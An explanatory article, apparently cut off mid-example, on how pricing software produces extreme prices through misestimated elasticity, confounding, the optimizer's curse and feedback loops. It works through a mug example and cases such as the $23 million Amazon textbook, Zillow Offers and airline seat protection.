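# Extreme prices from AI pricing agents: why they arise and what prevents them

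## What is a pricing agent, and when is its price an error?

A pricing agent is software that recommends or sets the prices a company charges. The simplest kind follows a rule written by its owner, such as staying a few cents below the cheapest rival. More complex kinds estimate how customers would respond to each possible price and pick the most profitable one, or try out prices and learn from the results. The newest kind uses a large language model, the sort of program behind ChatGPT, to choose prices. Airlines and hotels have used the simpler kinds for decades. Online marketplaces later made them available to small sellers with no pricing department.

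Most prices set by pricing agents are unremarkable, but occasionally one is absurd. *An Empirical Analysis of Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon Marketplace* (Chen, Mislove and Wilson, 2016) mentions a used textbook whose price two competing programs raised to $23 million. Explaining what is wrong with such a price requires a few terms from economics, which a single product can illustrate.

### A mug that costs $6 and sells at $10

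Suppose a shop sells a travel mug at $10. Each mug costs the shop $6, packaging included. That $6 is the marginal cost, meaning what one more unit costs the seller. (Rent and salaries stay out of it, since the shop pays them whether or not it sells another mug.)

At $10 the shop sells 100 mugs a week. Suppose also that every extra dollar on the price loses it 25 sales and every dollar off gains it 25. The demand curve, which gives the quantity customers would buy at each price *p*, is then

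Q(p) = 350 − 25p

and weekly profit is the margin on each mug times the number sold:

profit(p) = (p − 6) × (350 − 25p)

| Price | Mugs sold per week | Revenue | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 225 | $1,125 | −$225 |
| $7 | 175 | $1,225 | $175 |
| $9 | 125 | $1,125 | $375 |
| $10 | 100 | $1,000 | $400 |
| $11 | 75 | $825 | $375 |
| $13 | 25 | $325 | $175 |
| $14 | 0 | $0 | $0 |

So $10 is the best this shop can do, and small misses are cheap: a dollar either way costs it $25 a week.

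Elasticity measures how sensitive customers are to price. It is the percentage fall in quantity sold when the price rises by one per cent, written here as a positive number. At $10, a one per cent rise is ten cents and loses the shop 2.5 of its 100 sales, so the elasticity is 2.5. On the shop's straight-line demand curve, elasticity rises with the price, from 1 at $7 to 13 at $13.

No real shop has this whole table. It knows the row for $10, perhaps the row for $9 from last summer's sale, and has to guess the rest. A pricing agent has the same limitation. Its owner tells it to maximize a number, called the profit signal, which is either a forecast of the profit column or a record of the few rows the shop has tried.

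### Four kinds of agent

A rule-based repricer sets prices by applying instructions that a person fixed in advance. Its inputs are competitors' prices, sometimes their stock levels, and the seller's own costs and limits. It does not maximise profit or any other objective. *Pricing algorithms out of the box* (Calzolari and Hanspach, 2024) gives an example from the tool Prisync, a rule that charges €5 more than the cheapest competitor, provided the price stays at least €5 above cost. Other tools undercut rivals by a fixed step and jump back to a high price at regular intervals. Once the seller approves the rule, nobody has to approve the individual prices.

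Chen and colleagues looked for such rules in offers they recorded on 1,641 best-selling Amazon products over about four months in 2014 and 2015. They found 543 sellers whose prices closely tracked the lowest price on offer, the second-lowest, or Amazon's own, and changed at least 20 times on at least one product. Most followed the lowest or second-lowest price, and 70 per cent of those matching the lowest stayed within a dollar of it.

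*Algorithmic Pricing* (Spann, Bertini and colleagues, 2024) overstates this result, citing it as showing that a third of the sellers of best-selling products probably used algorithms. The actual share was 2.4 per cent of all sellers in the data, or 38 per cent of those who changed a price 20 times or more. The confusion may have started with the share of *products* that had at least one likely algorithmic seller, which was close to a third (513 of 1,641). Chen and colleagues also had to infer which sellers used algorithms, with no list of actual users to check against, and their method would miss a program that ignored all three targets.

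An optimiser of a fitted demand model first uses a statistical program to estimate a demand curve from past sales, prices, stock and other factors that seem to affect what customers buy. It then computes the expected result of each candidate price and returns the best one. According to the OECD's *Algorithmic pricing and competition in G7 jurisdictions* (2025), the calculation may also allow for competitors' expected responses. This agent maximises a forecast, which for the mug is the profit column calculated from estimated sales instead of real ones. Some companies have a manager approve the price, and others let the software apply it directly.

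The goal need not be profit, either. Spann and colleagues point out that a marketplace that suggests prices to its sellers usually takes a share of their revenue and does not know their costs, so it has a reason to suggest the price that maximizes their revenue. For the mug, that price is $7, which would raise the shop's weekly revenue from $1,000 to $1,225 but cut its profit from $400 to $175.

A reinforcement learner can set prices without a demand curve. It charges a price, records the profit, and gradually favours prices that have earned more, while occasionally trying others in case they do better. It maximises recorded profit, using its own past prices and results, and often rivals' prices, as inputs. Calzolari and Hanspach note that designs differ in how far ahead they count profit, how much they experiment, and whether the programmer builds in any economics, such as the fact that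 demand tends to fall as prices rise. A learner without that knowledge has to find out by trial that nobody buys the mug at $14. These trials cost real money, so vendors often do part of the training in simulated markets. Usually nobody approves each price, and it is hard to see how anybody could, because a manager who vetoed every odd price would also veto the experiments.

A language-model agent takes in text, such as an instruction, a product description, last month's sales or a list of competitors' prices, and writes back a price. The owner's prompt may well tell it to maximise profit, but unless the owner also gives it a way to do the calculation, no part of the program has to work out the profit at each price and compare them. An agent with access to a shop's systems can post the price itself, whereas a chatbot's price takes effect only if the shopkeeper approves and enters it. It is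 unclear how often agents post prices themselves. *AI and collusion* (2026), from Britain's Competition and Markets Authority, cites market simulations as the evidence on how such agents price, and acknowledges that the current reality of AI agents in business "may be modest".

### How widely companies use them, and who has the last word

Firms do not publicly report whether AI sets their prices, so nobody has a proper count of how many use it. In the Kansas City Fed's *Who Uses AI for Pricing?*, Adams, Liu and Miller (2026) used American job advertisements instead. The share of pricing jobs that called for AI skills rose more than tenfold between 2010 and 2024, and firms that were already large in 2010 were much more likely to be hiring for them. These figures measure recruitment, and a firm that rents its pricing software may never advertise such a job.

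Surveys give more direct numbers, but the organisations behind them have an interest in the results. Simon-Kucher, which sells pricing advice, surveyed over 2,200 business leaders in 28 countries for its *Global Pricing Study 2025* (2025). Of these, 41 per cent used AI software to gather market intelligence and 28 per cent used it for "real-time price optimization", according to the Associated Press' *Consumer Apprehension Grows as U.S. Retailers Adopt AI-Assisted Pricing Tools* (2026). The SBE Council (2026), an American small-business advocacy group, reports that six in ten small firms use pricing tools or plan to, a figure that overstates current use because it includes firms that only plan to use them.

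*Pricing Algorithms* (Friberg, 2025) used detailed information on which Swedish petrol stations ran which program between 2021 and 2023, and found mostly simple rules. Only a handful of stations used AI, while three of the four major chains ran rule-based software from outside suppliers. Vendors of online repricing tools claim to offer more advanced software. Of the 185 products that Calzolari and Hanspach catalogued, vendors described 55 per cent as using AI, 40 per cent as learning demand or its elasticity, and 27 per cent as teaching themselves. Calzolari and Hanspach could not inspect the software to check these claims.

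Definitions differ on whether the software must set the price itself or may only suggest one. Spann and colleagues count programs that automate price-setting, as does *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025). The Competition Bureau's *Algorithmic pricing and competition* (2025), a Canadian discussion paper, also includes programs that suggest a price to a human decision-maker. All 185 tools in Calzolari and Hanspach's catalogue can change prices unaided, because the catalogue excludes tools that could only monitor or advise. In rental housing, by contrast, YieldStar and similar programs give landlords recommendations, according to Canada's Competition Bureau (2025) at the close of an investigation into that market. McDonald's says that its own tool helps franchisees set their prices. Simon-Kucher's 28 per cent could include either arrangement.

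Speed matters here as much as formal authority. A marketplace repricer can change hundreds of prices within minutes, too fast for anyone to review them. A retail software executive told the Associated Press that grocers with electronic shelf labels typically update them on a schedule, often weekly. A person could in principle check those prices first. People also take back pricing decisions they have delegated. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which many participants adopted a pricing algorithm, but adoption fell as they gained experience, even in the version where adopting it meant handing over every decision. Repeated overrides were part of the reason.

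### Price errors, unacceptable prices and faults

When a strange price appears, people tend to say that the algorithm went wrong. That can mean any of three things.

An agent's price may be a price error, meaning that it earns the seller much less than another available price would, given how customers really respond. For example, a demand model that understates customers' sensitivity to price leads the agent to charge $13 for the mug, and weekly profit drops from $400 to $175.

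The price may be unacceptable, meaning that it scores well on the profit signal but the seller or its customers would reject it, or the law prohibits it. For example, two online poster sellers agreed not to undercut each other on Amazon's British marketplace and used pricing software to carry out the agreement. The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) ruled the agreement illegal in 2016.

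An extreme price may also come from a data-entry or software fault, with no optimisation involved. For example, an employee might leave out the decimal point and list the $10.00 mug at $1,000. Chen and colleagues found a milder case on Amazon, where old prices sometimes reappeared briefly after a change, although neither the sellers nor their software had restored them. This probably happened because a new price took up to 15 minutes to reach all of Amazon's computers.

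These problems have different causes, so they need different remedies. Better information about demand fixes a price error. With the true demand curve, the model would have returned $10. Better information doesn't fix an unacceptable price and may make the problem worse, because an agent that predicts customers perfectly will find the profitable but forbidden price more reliably. To prevent an unacceptable price, the owner has to change what the agent is allowed to do, change what it maximises, or have someone reject the price. A fault needs ordinary engineering, such as checks on what people type and tests before release. Changing the objective wouldn't help, because the objective didn't cause the fault.

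The categories can overlap, and the price alone does not show which one applies. A $100 mug could result from a bad forecast, a deliberate decision to overcharge the few customers with no alternative, or a typing mistake. The $23 million textbook counts as a price error because a lower price would have earned more, even though both programs followed their rules as written and neither used a profit signal. Project Nessie, a former Amazon pricing tool, is harder to classify. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleges that Amazon used it to find products whose price increases rivals would probably match, and made more than $1 billion in excess profit. Amazon says the allegation "grossly mischaracterize[s]" a tool meant to stop price matching from producing unsustainably low prices. By the FTC's account, the tool produced unacceptable prices, while by Amazon's it was a failed remedy for price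 errors. A trial is due in 2027.

Errors can also make prices too low, as Amazon's version shows. Jean-Manuel Izaret of the consultancy BCG told Spann and colleagues that he had seen pricing algorithms push prices down more than up, and other executives they interviewed worried about price wars. Prices that are too low attract less ridicule than a $23 million book but can cost the seller more. If the shop prices its mug too high, the worst outcome is that nobody buys one and the shop forgoes its $400 for the week. At $1, the demand curve gives 325 sales at a loss of $5 each, or $1,625 in total. The curve is drawn from ordinary weeks, so it probably underestimates how many mugs would sell at that price.

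A price below cost is not always a mistake, though. If the shop has a storeroom of mugs it cannot return, it has already spent the $6 on each one, and selling one more costs almost nothing, so $5 may be a good price.

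## How can a small mistake about demand produce an absurd price?

When an agent optimises a fitted demand model, an error in the demand estimate often does little harm. For example, the mug shop loses only $25 a week when its price is a dollar off. But some errors make the price wrong by a factor of ten, and these errors can look small.

### From elasticity to price

Instead of a straight line, analysts often fit a demand curve on which elasticity is the same number *e* at every price, because a single number then describes how customers respond. Demand is

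Q(p) = k × p^(−e)

where *k* reflects the size of the market. If each unit costs the seller *c*, profit is

profit(p) = (p − c) × k × p^(−e)

To find the best price, consider raising it by one per cent. The seller gains one per cent of *p* on the units it sells, and loses *e* per cent of its sales, each of which brought in a margin of *p* − *c*. At the best price the gain and the loss cancel out, so p = e × (p − c), and therefore

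p = c × e / (e − 1)

This holds only when *e* is above 1. With a cost of $6 and an elasticity of 2.5, the formula gives a price of $10 for the mug, as before, because the straight line also has an elasticity of 2.5 at that price.

Suppose the true elasticity is 2.5 at every price, but the agent's estimate is wrong. The agent has the correct sales figure for the $10 price, 100 mugs a week, so any curve it fits passes through that point.

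| Estimated elasticity | Recommended price | Forecast weekly profit | Actual weekly profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | $8 | $488 | $349 |
| 2.5 (correct) | $10 | $400 | $400 |
| 2 | $12 | $417 | $380 |
| 1.5 | $18 | $497 | $276 |
| 1.2 | $36 | $645 | $122 |
| 1.05 | $126 | $839 | $21 |

With an estimate of 1.2, the shop charges $36 and earns about 30 per cent of the profit it could have had. With 1.05, it charges $126 and earns about 5 per cent. (If its customers really follow the straight line, on which sales stop at $14, it earns nothing in either case.)

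A small error in estimating *e* can produce an absurd price because the formula divides by *e* − 1. When the estimate is far above 1, a small error barely changes the price. Lowering the estimate from 2.5 to 2.4, for example, adds 29 cents. When the estimate is close to 1, the divisor is nearly zero, so lowering the estimate from 1.2 to 1.1 adds $30.

Overestimates do much less damage. An estimate of 3.8 is as far above the true value as 1.2 is below it, yet it leads to a price of $8.14 and keeps about 90 per cent of the profit. Higher estimates bring the price closer to the $6 cost but never below it. So if an agent has the right cost, this formula can produce an absurdly high price but not an absurdly low one.

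At an elasticity of 1 or less, there is no finite best price. If the elasticity is exactly 1, the shop takes in $1,000 a week whatever it charges, whether it sells 100 mugs at $10, ten at $100 or one at $1,000. Fewer mugs cost less to supply, so profit rises from $400 to $940 to $994 and never peaks. Below 1, revenue also rises with the price. A program searching for the maximum will return the highest price its owner allows.

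No real product behaves like this at every price, because customers run out of money. An estimated elasticity of 0.9 at $10 may be accurate, and would be a good reason to charge more than $10. The mistake is to assume it is still 0.9 at $1,000.

### Two weeks of sales

A shop that has rarely changed its price has little evidence about elasticity. Suppose the mug shop has records of one ordinary week at $10, when it sold 100 mugs, and one sale week at $9, when it sold 125. The elasticity that fits both weeks is

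e = ln(125/100) / ln(10/9) ≈ 2.1

where ln is the natural logarithm. The formula then recommends $11.37, which is a little high but harmless.

But sales also vary by chance. If shoppers decide independently, weekly sales that average 125 will often be 11 higher or lower. If the shop had sold 112 mugs in the sale week, the estimated elasticity would have been 1.08 and the recommended price $85. With 110 sales, the estimate would have been 0.90, and the agent would have set the price at its ceiling.

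Such results are fairly common. The standard error, meaning the typical size of the error in an estimate, is here roughly

√(1/Q₁ + 1/Q₂) / ln(p₂/p₁)

which comes to about 1.3 for these two weeks. An estimate below 1 turns up whenever the shop happens to take in more money in the $10 week than in the $9 week, and that happens about one time in five. Because the gap between the two prices is in the divisor, testing prices further apart helps a great deal. One week at $8 and one at $12 would cut the standard error to about 0.4. They would also cost the shop $100 of profit each.

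An agent that fitted a straight line to the same sales would have recommended $13, which is much closer to the prices already observed. With 110 sales at $9 and 100 at $10, the line is Q = 200 − 10p, so sales stop at $20. On a straight line, the best price is halfway between the cost, $6 here, and the price at which sales stop.

The two kinds of curve differ this much because of extrapolation, the use of a fitted demand curve at prices the seller has never charged. Here is what each one predicts after the original two weeks, with 125 sales at $9 and 100 at $10:

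| Price | Mugs sold, straight line | Mugs sold, constant elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| $5 | 225 | 434 |
| $7 | 175 | 213 |
| $9 | 125 | 125 |
| $10 | 100 | 100 |
| $14 | 0 | 49 |
| $20 | 0 | 23 |

The two demand curves are almost identical between the tested prices, differing by only one mug at $9.50. But at $5, one predicts nearly twice the sales of the other, and at $20, one predicts no customers while the other predicts a weekly profit of about $320. Both curves fit the sales records exactly, so the records give no reason to prefer either. Another year of selling at $9 and $10 wouldn't help, because it would give more precise estimates of demand at those two prices but no information about demand at $20.

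The straight line is safer against absurdly high prices because its sales fall to zero at some price. That protection weakens when the estimated slope is shallow. If the shop had sold only 101 mugs in its sale week, the line would reach zero at $110 and the agent would recommend $58.

### Errors that more data won't fix

Errors caused by luck average out over enough weeks, but some others don't. The most familiar of these comes from sellers raising prices when demand is already high.

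Suppose the shop charges $11 in December, when people buy 20 per cent more mugs than usual at any given price. In an ordinary week it would sell 75 mugs at $11, so in a December week it sells 90. An agent that compares this with 100 sales at $10, and has no information about Christmas, will estimate an elasticity of 1.1 and recommend $63. Data from ten more Decembers would narrow the margin of error around this estimate without correcting it.

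Statisticians call this confounding, where something outside the model affects both price and sales. *Causality and Robust Optimization* (2020) gives the example of rain, which raises demand by more than the higher price on rainy days reduces it. If the model leaves out rain, high prices appear to go with high sales. The model may predict sales quite well as long as prices follow the weather, but it fails when an optimiser raises the price on a dry day. The problem is therefore hard to catch by checking predictions against past sales, which is the usual test of a forecasting model.

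Confounding can also make the elasticity estimate too high. *The Power and Limits of Predictive Approaches to Observational-Data-Driven Optimization* (2016) points out that companies often advertise a product and discount it at the same time. The advertising brings in extra buyers, and the model attributes them to the discount. If advertising had added 20 per cent to the mug shop's sales in the discount week, the shop would have sold 150 mugs at $9. The agent would have estimated an elasticity of 3.8 and recommended $8.11. That price isn't absurd, but the shop would earn about $310 instead of $400. The same paper proves that under certain assumptions about the market and the data, a seller who ignores confounding can still get reasonably close to the best profit. That is little reassurance for a seller who raised prices in busy periods, since the serious damage comes from underestimating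 elasticity.

Leaving out competitors' prices has a similar effect. Suppose the shop raised its price from $10 to $11 in the same week as its main rival raised its own, perhaps because shipping costs had risen for both, and lost only 10 of its 100 sales. Without the rival's price in its data, the agent again estimates 1.1 and recommends $63. But customers stayed because the rival had also become more expensive, so they won't stay if the shop raises its price alone.

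### The optimizer's curse

Even if a demand model's forecasts are right on average at every price, the price it recommends will tend to earn less than forecast. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that this follows from choosing the option with the best estimate, and gave the effect its name.

Suppose a shop would earn $100 a week at any of 20 prices. Its pricing agent estimates the profit at each price, with independent, normally distributed errors that average zero and have a standard deviation of $10. The agent then picks the price with the highest estimate. The largest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean, so the estimate for the chosen price averages about $119, though the shop earns only $100.

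Each of the 20 estimates is unbiased, so if the shop had chosen one price in advance, the forecast for that price would have been right on average. Picking the price with the highest forecast introduces the bias, because a forecast is more likely to be the highest when it is an overestimate.

In this example the shop is disappointed but loses nothing, since all 20 prices are equally good. More realistically, some prices are better than others. *Correction to* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives figures for a choice among three options. When all three are equally good, the chosen option falls short of its estimate by 0.85 standard deviations on average. When their true values lie one standard deviation apart, the best option is chosen 73 per cent of the time and the average shortfall is still 0.54. The original paper reported that shortfall as 0.22 because of an error in the simulation. So the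 curse shrinks as the options become easier to tell apart, but much more slowly than Smith and Winkler first reported.

The curse is worse when some of the agent's estimates are less precise than others. Averaging over *n* weeks divides the error by √n, so if one week at a price gives an estimate with a standard deviation of $20, sixteen weeks give one of $5. Suppose the shop has tested 19 prices for sixteen weeks each and the twentieth for only one week, and again all 20 really earn $100. If the estimates were equally precise, the agent would choose the twentieth price one time in twenty. Instead it chooses that price nearly one time in three, and the forecast in those cases averages about $122. The highest forecast is usually well above $100, and the sixteen-week forecasts are rarely that far off. The one-week forecast is just as likely to be far too low, but then the agent doesn't choose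 that price.

A worse price can win this way. Suppose one price earns $100 on average and another earns $90. If the shop has tested both for sixteen weeks, the worse one appears to earn more about 8 per cent of the time. If it has tested the worse one for only one week, that rises to 31 per cent.

In most shops, the barely tested prices are the extreme ones, such as $36 for a mug. If the agent fits one demand curve across all prices, one wrong elasticity raises the forecasts for all the high prices together. This weakens the curse, because the forecasts no longer have separate chances of being too high by luck. But the error also grows with distance from the tested prices, so the agent is likely to choose a price far from them. The table of elasticities above shows this pattern. Every wrong estimate came with a forecast above $400, and the worst price had the best forecast. The forecasts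 had to exceed $400 because the agent could always have stayed at $10, where every curve gives $400, and it moved only when its curve gave more at another price.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to move each estimate towards the value expected beforehand, and to move the noisiest estimates furthest. If prices in this shop usually earn around $100, give or take $10, the standard Bayesian calculation keeps 80 per cent of a sixteen-week estimate's distance from $100 and only 20 per cent of a one-week estimate's. A one-week forecast of $122 shrinks to about $104, which is below the $107 or so that remains of a sixteen-week forecast of $109. The method depends on a sensible starting expectation.

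### Fifty beers in Tokyo

*Unbiased Objective Estimation in Predictive Optimization* (Ito, Yabe and Fujimaki, 2018), a paper from the Japanese company NEC, comes closest to measuring how large this bias is when software sets real prices. It first proves that the bias exists whenever a program maximises an unbiased estimate of profit. The program chooses the prices with the highest forecast, so their forecast is at least as high as the one for the truly best prices. The forecast for the best prices is right on average, so the winning forecast averages at least the best achievable profit. But the chosen prices cannot earn more than that, and they earn less whenever the program has picked wrongly.

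They illustrate this with a coin. Someone tosses a fair coin three times and then bets on whichever side came up more often, earning a dollar for each win. Based on those three tosses, the bet appears to earn 75 cents on average, but it actually earns 50.

Ito and colleagues first tested pricing in simulations where they knew the true demand. Each product's sales depended on its own price and, more weakly, on the price of every other product. The program estimated all these effects from 500 observations and then chose one of five price levels for each product. As the number of products grew, the chosen prices earned less compared with the best possible prices, while the program's forecast rose further above what the best prices would earn. This makes sense because with 60 products, the program had to estimate 3,600 effects of one price on one product's sales.

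Ito and colleagues then studied a medium-sized supermarket in Tokyo and its 50 regularly sold beers. They fitted demand models to 1,063 days of sales, from January 2012 to November 2014, and had the program choose prices for the following day. The supermarket had been making a gross profit of 106,348 yen on these beers. The program forecast that its own prices would raise this to 490,502 yen, an increase of 361 per cent. They call this "obviously unrealistically huge".

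They tested two corrections. The first chooses prices with one part of the data and evaluates them with the other, so a lucky error in the first part no longer inflates the forecast. This makes the forecast too pessimistic, because the program has less data to choose with. The second adds a little noise to the demand estimates, optimises again and records how much the forecast profit rises. They prove that the rate of this rise equals the bias, so subtracting it gives a forecast that is very nearly right on average. This correction worked well in the simulations, and for the beers it lowered the forecast to 124,477 yen, 17 per cent above what the supermarket was earning.

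Nobody ever charged those prices, so we don't know what profit they would have produced. The evidence for the 17 per cent estimate is that the method worked in simulations and the number looks reasonable. The evidence against the 361 per cent estimate is much stronger, because no plausible change in beer prices could more than quadruple the profit.

The correction changes only the forecast, so it can stop a manager from believing in a 361 per cent gain but does not find better prices. It also assumes that the demand estimates are right on average. If the supermarket discounted beer in the weeks when people were thirstiest, the estimates were confounded and the corrected figure is wrong too. *Off-Policy Evaluation with Policy-Dependent Optimization Response* (2022) divides the error in such a forecast into one part that comes from estimation and another that comes from optimising, and a seller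 has to deal with both.

*Optimization Beyond Prediction* (2016), by two of the three NEC researchers, had already shown the gap between forecast and reality, but its results for prices were more reassuring. As the simulated demand estimates got worse, the forecasts drifted away from the truth, but the chosen prices stayed nearly optimal. More data narrowed the gap. The researchers still considered it a serious problem, because a user who cannot trust the forecast cannot judge the risk of following the recommendation, and they advised keeping prediction errors below about 20 per cent in that setting. A limited price range may partly explain why the prices stayed nearly optimal. In the 2018 simulations, which reused the earlier paper's set-up, the highest price the program could choose was only two-thirds above the lowest, so it could not have produced a $126 mug however wrong its estimates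 were.

Later work has mostly refined the correction. *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) offers one for a wider class of decisions, and *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) notes that the NEC method relies on errors that follow a bell curve. Ito and colleagues wanted a range of likely profits as well as a single corrected number, but neither of their methods supplies that range. Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, whose research SciTechDaily describes, have developed such ranges for the similar problem of judging the programme that looked most effective out of several. *Estimating profitable price bounds for prescriptive price optimization* (2025) still lists optimistic bias as one of the field's two main challenges, along with the amount of computation required. The literature has many proofs and simulations, but no trial in which a shop charges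 the optimised prices and compares its takings with the forecast.

### Zillow's houses

Selection among estimates can also hurt a company when its customers do the selecting. Zillow, an American property website, ran a business called Zillow Offers that bought houses for cash, lightly renovated them and resold them. Its pricing software recommended what to pay, so errors hurt the company when the recommended price was too high.

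Suppose Zillow offers to buy houses worth $300,000 at its own estimates, which are right on average, with a standard deviation of 5 per cent, or $15,000. Suppose also that owners know what their houses are worth and sell only if the offer is at least that much. Half of them receive a low offer and decline. The other half accept, and Zillow overpays them by $12,000 on average. As with the 20 prices, selection introduces a bias that the full set of estimates doesn't have.

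In November 2021, Zillow (2021) announced that it was closing its home-buying business and cutting about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down its houses by $304 million because it had bought them in the third quarter for more than it now expected to sell them for. It expected another $240 million to $265 million of losses in the fourth quarter. Zillow had bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter and sold 3,032, according to Michigan Public (2021). Kiger (2021), in an article for Stanford's business school, puts the write-downs at about $30,000 per house in stock.

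*Why is Intermediating Houses so Difficult?* (Buchak, Matvos and colleagues, 2020) had described the danger a year earlier. A company that makes offers within a day cannot inspect houses carefully, so its valuations are less accurate and it attracts owners who know about problems the software has missed, which economists call adverse selection. This is worse than the ordinary optimizer's curse, because the owners pick out the company's mistakes instead of leaving them to chance. Tomasz Piskorski, a co-author, writes for Columbia Business School that an error of just above 5 per cent of a home's value can be enough to draw in problem houses and make the business collapse. Zillow had reason to worry, because half of its published estimates for houses not on the market were off by more than 6.9 per cent, according to *Zillow's home-buying debacle shows how hard it is to use AI*. However, the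 company did not have to rely on those estimates alone when it made an offer.

Zillow's chief executive, Rich Barton, gave a different explanation on the company's earnings call, blaming forecasting. Zillow had to predict house prices three to six months ahead, and it had aimed to keep its return on each house within 2 per cent of break-even. But it made 5.76 per cent in the second quarter of 2021 and expected to lose between 5 and 7 per cent in the fourth. Barton said the forecasts had missed "in both directions", through a pandemic, a temporary freeze in the housing market and then a record rise in prices.

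The gain in the second quarter is good evidence for his version. If owners' choices alone had caused the loss, Zillow should have lost money in both quarters. A swing from profit to loss looks more like a market-wide error, in which the software misjudged where all prices were going. But a rising market can also hide overpayment for a while, so the gain doesn't rule out the possibility that owners mainly accepted offers that were too high. Barton said on the same call that only about 10 per cent of serious sellers who asked for an offer took it, which left a lot of room for owners to pick the generous ones. He also described a backlog in processing houses, and such delays give prices more time to change before a house is sold.

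Investors who are suing Zillow blame its managers. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group Inc* (2024), an order of the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington, summarises their allegation that Zillow started a programme called Project Ketchup to catch up with its competitors. Purchasing managers allegedly raised the software's offers by as much as 7 per cent, and the number of houses Zillow bought more than doubled in a single quarter. An earlier order in the case, *Barua v. Zillow Group Inc et al* (2022), adds the allegation that a new kind of automatic offer, introduced in February 2021, removed the pricing expert from the process. According to Law Street Media's account of the complaint, the software had at first underestimated how fast prices were rising, so owners turned down its offers and Zillow missed its buying targets. These claims remain untested, and Law360 reports that the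 trial is set for September 2027. They have some support from Amit Seru, a Stanford economist who worked with Buchak, who also says in Kiger's article that Zillow bid more for standard houses than its own model recommended.

If managers did add 7 per cent, that alone could turn a break-even purchase into the loss that Zillow expected in the fourth quarter, and the software would account for much less of it. Comparing the software's estimates with later sale prices, both for the houses Zillow bought and for those whose owners refused its offer, would help separate the explanations. If the houses Zillow failed to buy sold for about the estimate while those it bought sold for less, selection contributed to the loss. If both groups sold for less, the forecast was wrong for the whole market. If the houses Zillow bought sold for the estimate but for less than it had paid, the managers' additions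 caused the loss. Zillow's quarterly results do not break the losses down this way.

On any of these explanations, almost no individual offer would have looked absurd. A reviewer would not have been alarmed to see Zillow pay $320,000 for a house worth $300,000, but Zillow made mistakes of that size thousands of times, and that caused the losses.

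## How do pricing programs drive prices to extremes by feedback?

In April 2011, two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology text, were on sale on Amazon for more than a million dollars each. This is the $23 million textbook that Chen and colleagues mention, although they describe it as used. Each seller's program calculated its price from the other's, and together the two rules raised both prices every day. Neither program seems to have estimated demand, so bad demand estimates do not explain the price.

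### Two rules that multiply

The biologist Michael Eisen worked out the sellers' pricing rules in a blog post, *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* (2011). A member of his lab had tried to buy a copy and found 15 used ones from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. The new copies belonged to two established booksellers, profnath and bordeebook. Eisen kept reloading the page and found that once a day, profnath set its price to 0.9983 times bordeebook's. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new one.

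A full round multiplies the price by both factors:

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

So each price rose by about 26.8 per cent a round and doubled roughly every three days. Bordeebook was asking $2,198,177.95 when Eisen's lab first looked, according to Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook*. Ten rounds multiply that by about 10.78, to $23.7 million. With the factors unrounded, the result is within $50 of the peak price of $23,698,655.93. The dates also fit ten daily rounds, since Eisen watched the prices from 8 to 18 April, according to a CNN report quoted in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011).

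Eisen could only guess why the sellers had chosen these rules. He supposed that profnath had a copy and wanted to be the cheapest by a tiny margin. Bordeebook's rule puzzled him because it guaranteed that bordeebook would be more expensive. Perhaps bordeebook expected buyers to pay extra for its much longer record of good ratings. Eisen thought it more likely that bordeebook had no copy and planned to buy profnath's if an order came in, so it had to charge more than profnath did.

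If these guesses are right, both rules make sense, and either would have produced an ordinary price against a rival whose price held steady. Neither program had to maximise anything for the price to reach $23 million. If one seller charges *a* times its rival's price and the rival charges *b* times the first seller's, each round multiplies both prices by *a* × *b*. Prices climb without limit if the product is above 1 and sink towards zero if it is below 1. For example, two sellers who each undercut the other by one per cent will halve their prices in about 35 rounds.

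Prices rise much more slowly when rules add a fixed amount. If one seller undercuts by a cent and the other charges $5 more than its rival, the price rises by $4.99 a round and takes about 200,000 rounds to reach a million dollars. The loop also requires each rule to depend only on the other seller's price. A third new copy at an ordinary price would probably have ended the climb, because a rule for undercutting the cheapest new copy would have set a price just below that one instead.

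On 19 April, profnath's price dropped to $106.23 and bordeebook's followed to $134.97. Under the old rules, the price would have taken about 41 rounds to return to $2.2 million, so at one round a day the original climb may have lasted six weeks before Eisen's lab found the book at that price. The price soon started rising again and reached $237.19 by 23 April, as Anderson (2011) reported in *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon*. The old rules would have taken it to about $349 by then at the same pace, so one of the sellers may have changed something, though evidently not enough to stop the rise.

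### When sales confirm a wrong forecast

A single program can also create a feedback loop if its decisions affect the sales data it uses for its next forecast. The best-studied example comes from airlines, where the software often leaves the fares unchanged and decides how many seats to sell at each one. It reserves some seats for customers who will pay the full fare, and the number reserved is called the protection level. *Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) analyses how the protection level can fall flight after flight.

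Suppose a plane has 100 seats, a full fare of $400 and a discount fare of $200. Under Littlewood's rule, the standard method, the airline holds back another seat for full-fare customers as long as the chance of selling it at the full fare is greater than the discount fare divided by the full fare, which is one half here. The airline therefore holds back as many seats as it expects to sell at the full fare on a typical flight. Suppose it forecasts that it will sell the same number of full-fare seats as it did on the last flight.

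Each flight attracts 90 travellers. Twenty buy only full-fare tickets, perhaps because they need tickets they can change. The other 70 book earlier and would pay $400 if they had to, but they take a $200 ticket if one is available. The software's demand model leaves out customers who would buy either ticket, so it treats the number of full-fare tickets sold as the number of people willing to pay the full fare. The airline starts by keeping back 60 seats.

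| Flight | Seats kept for full fare | Discount tickets sold | Full-fare tickets sold | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 40 | 50 | $28,000 |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 40 | $26,000 |
| 3 | 40 | 60 | 30 | $24,000 |
| 4 | 30 | 70 | 20 | $22,000 |
| 5 | 20 | 70 | 20 | $22,000 |

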